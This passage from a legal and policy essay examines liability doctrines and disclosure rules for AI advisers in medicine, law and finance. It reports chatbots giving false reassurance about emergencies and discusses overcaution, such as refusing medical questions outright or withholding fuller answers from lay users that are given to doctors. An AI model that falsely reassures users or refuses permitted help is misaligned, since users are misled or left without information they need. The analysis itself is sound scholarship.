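The undertaking argument works much better for the woman with headaches than for the benzodiazepine patient. The answer calmed her justified fear, which left her worse off than if she had never asked. The benzodiazepine patient knew that the answer didn't include the requested schedule, and could still go to urgent care, as it advised, or look for the Ashton Manual. The parents in *Florence*, by contrast, did not know that the guard was missing that day. A plain refusal increases the risk only if the user has given up another source of help because they expected the chatbot to help.

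So the doctrine probably covers false reassurance but not most open refusals. The allegations in *Winters* are of false reassurance. A developer could reduce its legal risk by having its chatbot refuse medical questions outright, as many early chatbots did, but that would make the omissions IatroBench measures worse.

Causation is another difficulty, because a claimant must usually show that a fuller answer would have changed the outcome. Gringras says section 323 requires only an increased risk and cites *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978), a Pennsylvania hospital case. That reading is a little generous, because *Hamil* lets a jury infer causation from an increased risk but still requires it to be persuaded that the carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. A claimant may need to prove less in states that compensate for a lost chance. Washington's highest court allowed such a claim in *Herskovits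 v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), where a delayed cancer diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%.

### What the model "knew"

Gringras's most serious accusation is that a company's system identified a fatal illness and suppressed the finding. To prove this, a claimant could ask the same model the patient's question again, this time as a doctor, and show the court the fuller answer. Gringras also notes that chat logs record exactly what the user read, whereas patients and doctors often dispute what was said in a consultation.

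The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot told the user, but the second answer, given to a doctor, is weaker evidence of what it deliberately left out. Models can answer the same question differently each time, and by the time of a trial the company may have changed or retired the version the patient used. A full answer to a doctor shows that the model could produce the diagnosis, but not that it had reached that diagnosis in the patient's conversation and withheld it.

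A claimant may not need to prove that the chatbot could have given a better answer. Section 323 concerns reasonable care, so it could be enough that a carefully designed medical chatbot would have mentioned a tumor. This standard is also fairer between companies. If liability depended on proving that the model could have done better, Llama 4's developer would be safer than Claude's because its model gave poor answers to everyone, and a company could escape liability by making its model's answers to doctors worse. Evidence that a company knew its model gave doctors better answers than other users, and did nothing, would matter more for punitive damages. Gringras compares this with *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), where Ford had known that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision.

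### Advice for someone nobody has examined

A doctor who receives a drug schedule from a chatbot can check it against the patient's history, watch for withdrawal symptoms and change the dose, while a patient at home has only the schedule. The same schedule can therefore be safe to give a doctor but dangerous to give a patient, which weakens the claim that the answer the chatbot gives doctors is a ready-made safer design for everyone.

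In the benzodiazepine example, IatroBench's model answer includes a ten-day reduction schedule that one physician wrote and no independent expert has approved. The Food and Drug Administration recommends reducing these drugs gradually, on a plan tailored to the patient. Gemini 3 Pro advised even the psychiatrist against a ten-day reduction and suggested a bridge prescription, a short supply to last until the next appointment. That answer received an omission score of 1.0, although it may have been the safer advice.

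Ruani (2025), in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, makes the opposite complaint to Gringras's, that developers did not build these systems to caution users or withhold advice when safety is at stake, and released them without mandatory safety trials. Both complaints can be true of the same product. ChatGPT Health told some people with emergencies to see a doctor in a day or two, which was too little caution, but refusing to discuss their symptoms would have been too much caution of the wrong kind.

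An AI adviser can avoid some of this conflict by treating warnings about danger differently from dosing advice. It can say without an examination that headaches with failing peripheral vision can mean a tumor and need urgent attention, and under *Montgomery* that is the information a patient most needs. A personal drug schedule or insulin dose depends on facts the adviser may not have, so it can reasonably withhold those specifics if it explains why, lists the symptoms that need emergency care and tells the patient to ask about a bridge prescription.

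That compromise is less satisfactory for people who cannot reach a doctor. Gringras cites a figure of more than 580,000 health questions a day from parts of the United States classified as hospital deserts. Without a chatbot's imperfect schedule, those users may stop the drug suddenly when their pills run out. However, fuller answers might help them less than Gringras hopes. In a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), language models alone identified the medical condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used them for advice did no better than a control group.

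## Whether regulations for AI in medicine, law and finance require uncertainty to be stated

Regulators can set disclosure requirements in advance and apply them to every developer, while courts decide what an adviser should have disclosed only after someone has been hurt. The United States had a detailed disclosure rule for predictive software in hospitals, known as the "model card" rule, but the federal government decided in October 2026 to abolish it.

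### A label with 31 items

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

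Many of these systems include predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), usually called HTI-1, required developers to give users 31 "source attributes", in nine groups, explaining each predictive tool they supplied from January 2025.

| Group | Items | What the developer had to describe |
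|---|---|---|
| Origin and output | 4 | Who built and funded the tool, and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | The training data and the variables used |
| Fairness | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, and how |
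| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the original and outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How anyone monitors validity and fairness over time |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool |

Validity here means how well the tool's predictions match what happens to patients. HTI-1 did not set a minimum score or require a particular measure. A developer with no results from outside data could mark those results as unavailable, and a hospital would then at least have known that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere.

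A model can perform much worse in outside tests than in its developer's own. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large American vendor of health-records software, on patients at a Michigan hospital. Its AUROC, the chance that it gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of those it flagged had the condition. Epic later overhauled the model.

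HTI-1 also made developers manage the risks of their tools and publish a summary of how they did so. According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, the rule probably covered language models that a certified developer supplied to support medical decisions. It did not cover a patient's use of ChatGPT on their own phone.

The card's main readers were people working in hospitals and clinics, whom Healthcare Dive describes as "a limited set of identified users". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on screen by drilling down or following a link. Patients had no right to see the card, even if the tool had influenced their treatment.

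All the performance information on the card was system-level disclosure. A doctor could learn from it how often the sepsis alert was right overall, but the card was the same for a patient with complete blood tests and for one whose results were missing. Some tools print a probability for each patient, and a well-calibrated "40% risk of sepsis" is a form of answer-level disclosure. HTI-1 required the developer to describe such an output but not to provide one, so a tool that printed only "high risk" could comply.

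### How HTI-5 removes the label

ONC proposed removing the model card requirements in December 2025 and released the final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. The rule cuts 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The model card requirements were in one of the revised criteria. Developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or follow the risk-management requirements (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

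The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the same date for the rule as a whole, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers may still publish model cards, and hospitals may require them when buying a tool.

In its proposal, ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards. It said there was "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed any of the attributes. Healthcare Dive reported that ONC also had no evidence that the requirements had improved patient care, for example by leading hospitals to drop a deficient algorithm. Certified developers complained that their health AI competitors did not have to meet the same requirements, and ONC thought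 removing the burden would encourage innovation.

ONC kept this reasoning in the final rule and added that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Tom Keane, the head of ONC, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers every change in the rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

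### The objections

Most commenters opposed removing the model cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that clinicians were never the main readers. A nurse has no reason to open a card that the hospital's AI committee has already studied, but the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance staff could use it to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to check whether the tool performed as promised.

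The California Department of Justice (2026) made the most detailed case, in a letter from Attorney General Rob Bonta. His office began asking hospitals about their algorithms in 2022. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally could not see how it worked because the vendor treated the details as proprietary. Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. The survey is weak evidence that people use transparency labels, since those who join such a group probably favor transparency already and may call a label important without reading it.

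Bonta gave several examples of what can go wrong. One was an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending to measure medical need, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they had less access to care and less was spent on them. Another was a company, Pieces Technologies, that made false claims to hospitals about its AI. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. In a 2024 settlement with the Texas attorney general, it denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure in future. If regulations require companies to state an error rate, someone must be able to check it for the requirement to be useful.

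ONC's argument from missing evidence is weak. Developers had to supply the cards from January 2025, and ONC proposed abolishing them that December. Hospitals often take longer than that to choose, install and evaluate software, so the lack of published research could mean either that the cards did not help or that nobody had finished studying them.

ONC was right that the requirements were uneven, because a hospital could buy a similar tool from an uncertified company without receiving a card. But the two safeguards it pointed to also have gaps. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables such as race, sex or age, and Bonta argued that the cards were how hospitals could identify them.

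ONC's decision is harder to defend given how it handled another proposal. It had also planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but dropped the plan after most commenters objected. According to Gayed's *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), healthcare providers feared having to check for these features themselves, and small and rural providers worried that they lacked the bargaining power to get the features into a contract. A rural hospital has the same difficulty getting a large vendor to reveal how often its sepsis alert is wrong.

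Hospitals that cannot get error rates from the developer will have to measure them themselves. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests (58%) that the AI had not. That 58% is not an error rate, because the AI may have been right to leave some of those requests to a person. But a hospital that keeps such records can check which were errors.

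### European duties that start in 2027 and 2028

The European Union's AI Act requires similar information for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks to health and safety. When appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes providers declare their accuracy figures and the metrics they used. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy, and neither does proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence.

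These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

Article 13 also requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. A regulator could read this as requiring a confidence score where the output would otherwise mislead. If an AI labels two moles "benign", one at 99% confidence and the other at 55%, a dermatologist who sees only the label can hardly interpret the second one properly. But Article 13 does not mention confidence in a particular output, and a provider could argue that printing the overall accuracy in the instructions is enough.

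Even on the generous reading, the patient might learn nothing. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. That definition covers a hospital but not a patient at home who asks a chatbot about a mole.

Many AI advisers also fall outside the high-risk category. The category includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not a chatbot that tells a tenant how to answer an eviction notice. It includes systems that set prices for life and health insurance, but not ones that recommend investments. Whether a health chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its developer gives it, so a company has a reason to say its product provides only general information.

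The Act gives ordinary users two narrower rights. Under Article 50, providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. A bank could tell a rejected borrower that income and past defaults counted most without disclosing how certain the system was, even if it had come close to recommending approval.

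### What the FDA asks developers to show doctors

American law exempts some software for health professionals from FDA regulation of medical devices. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. Programs that analyze medical images do not qualify, so the AI that flagged a brain bleed in the mock-juror experiment would count as a medical device.

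The FDA explains how to meet this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. It recommends telling doctors in plain language what the software is for, how its logic works, what data the developer used and how well the software performed in clinical tests. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or unexpected data.

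That last recommendation comes closer to answer-level disclosure than anything in HTI-1. Suppose a program suggests a standard dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body. Under the guidance, the program should add something like "No kidney test in the past year", which gives the doctor a specific reason to doubt the suggested dose. The warning would not appear for a patient with a recent test. But the program would not have to show how likely the dose was to be wrong, and the guidance is not binding.

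Before the January revision, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible when the medicine is settled, since adding poor options would confuse the doctor. But an overconfident system will too often miss reasonable alternatives, and the doctor will then see a single recommendation with no sign of doubt.

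In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on labeling AI that counts as a medical device. It recommends that the labeling say the device uses AI, describe its inputs and outputs, and report its performance and known limitations. It suggests a model card as one way to present this information. A developer could follow this advice and still have the device print "no bleed detected" for both a clear scan and a blurred one, without indicating that the second result is less certain.

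The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so a program that gives patients treatment recommendations can be a device. The FDA looks at what the developer intends the product to do. A company that tells users not to rely on its chatbot for diagnosis can argue that the chatbot is not a medical device, even if users regularly ask it for diagnoses.

### California's rules on who is speaking

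Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the beginning and end of an audio message. The message must also explain how to contact a human.

The contact instructions are more useful than the notice itself, because they give patients a way to check the answer. The notice only tells patients that AI wrote the message, and it is the same for every answer, like the disclaimer tax advisers once put on every email.

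AB 3030 does not require a notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exception makes sense when the professional checks the facts, since they then take responsibility for them. But the law does not say how thorough the review must be, so a doctor who glances at 80 drafts between appointments can also remove the notice, and patients will reasonably assume that the doctor has approved every sentence.

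Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids companies that develop or deploy AI from using wording or design that implies that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. A chatbot could not call itself "Dr. Lee" or claim that a nurse had written its reply. It could say "I am an AI, and this pain is not dangerous" without breaking this law, even if that certainty were unjustified, because the statement does not imply that a licensed human is giving the advice.

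### Lawyers who use AI

In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee explained how its model rules for lawyers apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do, and must check its output as much as the task requires. A lawyer who uses AI to generate ideas for a contract may need to check less than one who asks it for precedents to cite in court.

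A lawyer must tell the client about their use of AI if the client asks, if the terms of the engagement require it, or if the AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case. For example, a lawyer who relies on an AI's estimate of a trial's likely outcome should tell the client before the client decides whether to settle.

The opinion does not explicitly require the lawyer to pass on the AI's confidence in that estimate. But the ordinary rules already require lawyers to explain a matter well enough for the client to make an informed decision. If the AI estimated a 60% chance of winning from five similar cases, a client considering a settlement would want to know both numbers. The lawyer may be unable to supply them, because the opinion places no duties on the company that made the tool.

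The committee concluded that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into some AI tools. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough, because the client has to understand the particular risk. The committee could reasonably have applied the same approach to unreliable answers, but it relied mainly on the lawyer's duty to check them.

### Exaggerated and promissory claims in finance

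American financial regulators restrict overconfidence more directly. Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokerage firms, requires the firms' communications to be fair and balanced and bars any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading statement or claim." FINRA says firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them.

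This rule applies to what a firm tells customers, so it can cover individual chatbot answers. A broker's chatbot that wrote "This fund will return 8% next year" would break it. "This fund could return 8% next year" would be safer if the answer also explained the risks, but the customer still would not know whether 8% was likely. The rule is similar to the Justice Department's limits on forensic testimony, which forbid examiners to exaggerate but do not require them to give an error rate.

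FINRA also wrote Rule 2214 for interactive programs that estimate the likelihood of different investment outcomes, for example by telling a customer that their savings have an 82% chance of lasting until age 95. Firms had to explain the method, its main assumptions and its limitations, and add a notice that the results were hypothetical and not guaranteed.

The 82% is that customer's chance that the savings will last if the assumptions about future markets are right, so it may not show how far to trust the program. If a slightly different assumption would lower the figure to 60%, the customer needs to know that, and would not learn it from a general notice that the figures are hypothetical.

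A separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids investment advisers to advertise material facts they could not substantiate. In March 2024 two firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The advertising rule mostly covers communications to more than one person, so it is better suited to a claim on a website than to a chatbot's private answer to one customer.

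These rules cover regulated firms, so a general-purpose chatbot that recommends shares may fall outside them unless its developer counts as a broker or an investment adviser. The same confident sentence about a fund could therefore break these rules on a brokerage's website but not in ChatGPT.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 but Congress has not passed, would use a reward instead of a penalty. It would make AI developers immune from civil lawsuits over errors their products made while a doctor, lawyer or other "learned professional" was using them to serve a client. The professional could still be sued for malpractice.

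To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that govern the model's behavior. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure. The immunity would not cover developers who acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct, or cases where a patient or client used the AI directly.

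Lummis's bill resembles the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug maker can meet its duty by warning the doctor. The argument for the bill is that professionals know their clients and can check an AI's work, while developers cannot predict every use. A developer that now keeps its failure rates secret for fear of lawsuits might publish them in return for protection.

Under the bill, the doctor would carry the liability without the information needed to judge a particular answer. Suppose the developer discloses that its model misses 10% of drug interactions. A doctor who asks about two drugs and reads "no interaction" cannot tell whether this is one of the misses. If the patient is harmed, the developer is immune because it disclosed the error rate, and the doctor has to explain why they trusted the answer. The bill would be fairer if immunity also required the model to show its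 sources and state its confidence.

The word "known" creates another problem, because a developer that tests its model less will know of fewer failures. The exception for recklessness might apply to a company that deliberately avoided testing, but probably not to one that simply tested too little. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which takes nearly the opposite approach, a warning does not excuse a defective product.

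### None of them requires answer-level confidence

None of these rules requires an AI adviser to state how sure it is of a particular answer. The table shows what each one requires or recommends.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | That the adviser is an AI | How well the system performs | How sure it is of this answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 | Model cards end December 28, 2026 | Not as a separate notice | Required, for hospital and clinic users | Not required |
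| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Start December 2027 or August 2028 | Covered by Article 50 instead | Required, for deployers | Not required |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Current, not binding | Not a separate item | Recommended, for professionals | Not required, but recommends showing missing data |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Published as a draft in January 2025 | Recommended | Recommended | Not required |
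| AB 3030 | In force | Required, for patients | Not required | Not required |
| AB 489 | In force | Bars posing as a licensed human | Not required | Not required |
| Opinion 512 | Advisory | Sometimes, for clients | Lawyers must understand the limits | Not required |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | In force | Not required | Not required | Not required, but bars exaggerated claims |
| RISE Act | Proposed | Not required | Limits and failure modes, in return for immunity | Not required |

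None of the rules in the table specifically requires the general disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" either, although it is the disclosure chatbot users see most often. Companies add it by choice, partly because they hope it will help them in court.

Performance figures go mainly to businesses and professionals, while patients mostly learn only that they are dealing with an AI. This makes some sense, because a hospital can evaluate a validation study better than most patients can. But the arrangement works badly when no professional is involved, because a person using a chatbot at home has to decide alone whether to trust its answers and has the least information about how often they are wrong.

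Regulators also have a practical reason to prefer system-level disclosure. They can inspect one document before a product goes on sale, whereas checking answer-level confidence means testing thousands of answers and retesting whenever the model changes. A law requiring a percentage on every answer could also make things worse if nobody checked calibration, because a developer could comply by printing "95%" on all of them.

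If all the medical rules in the table had applied to GPT-4o when Scott Winters asked about the tenderness in his groin, he would have known that he was talking to an AI and how to reach a human. A hospital could also have read how often the system missed emergencies. The rules would still have allowed GPT-4o to tell him that the tenderness was "not something dangerous". FINRA's ban on unwarranted claims comes closest to forbidding that statement, but it applies only to brokerage firms.
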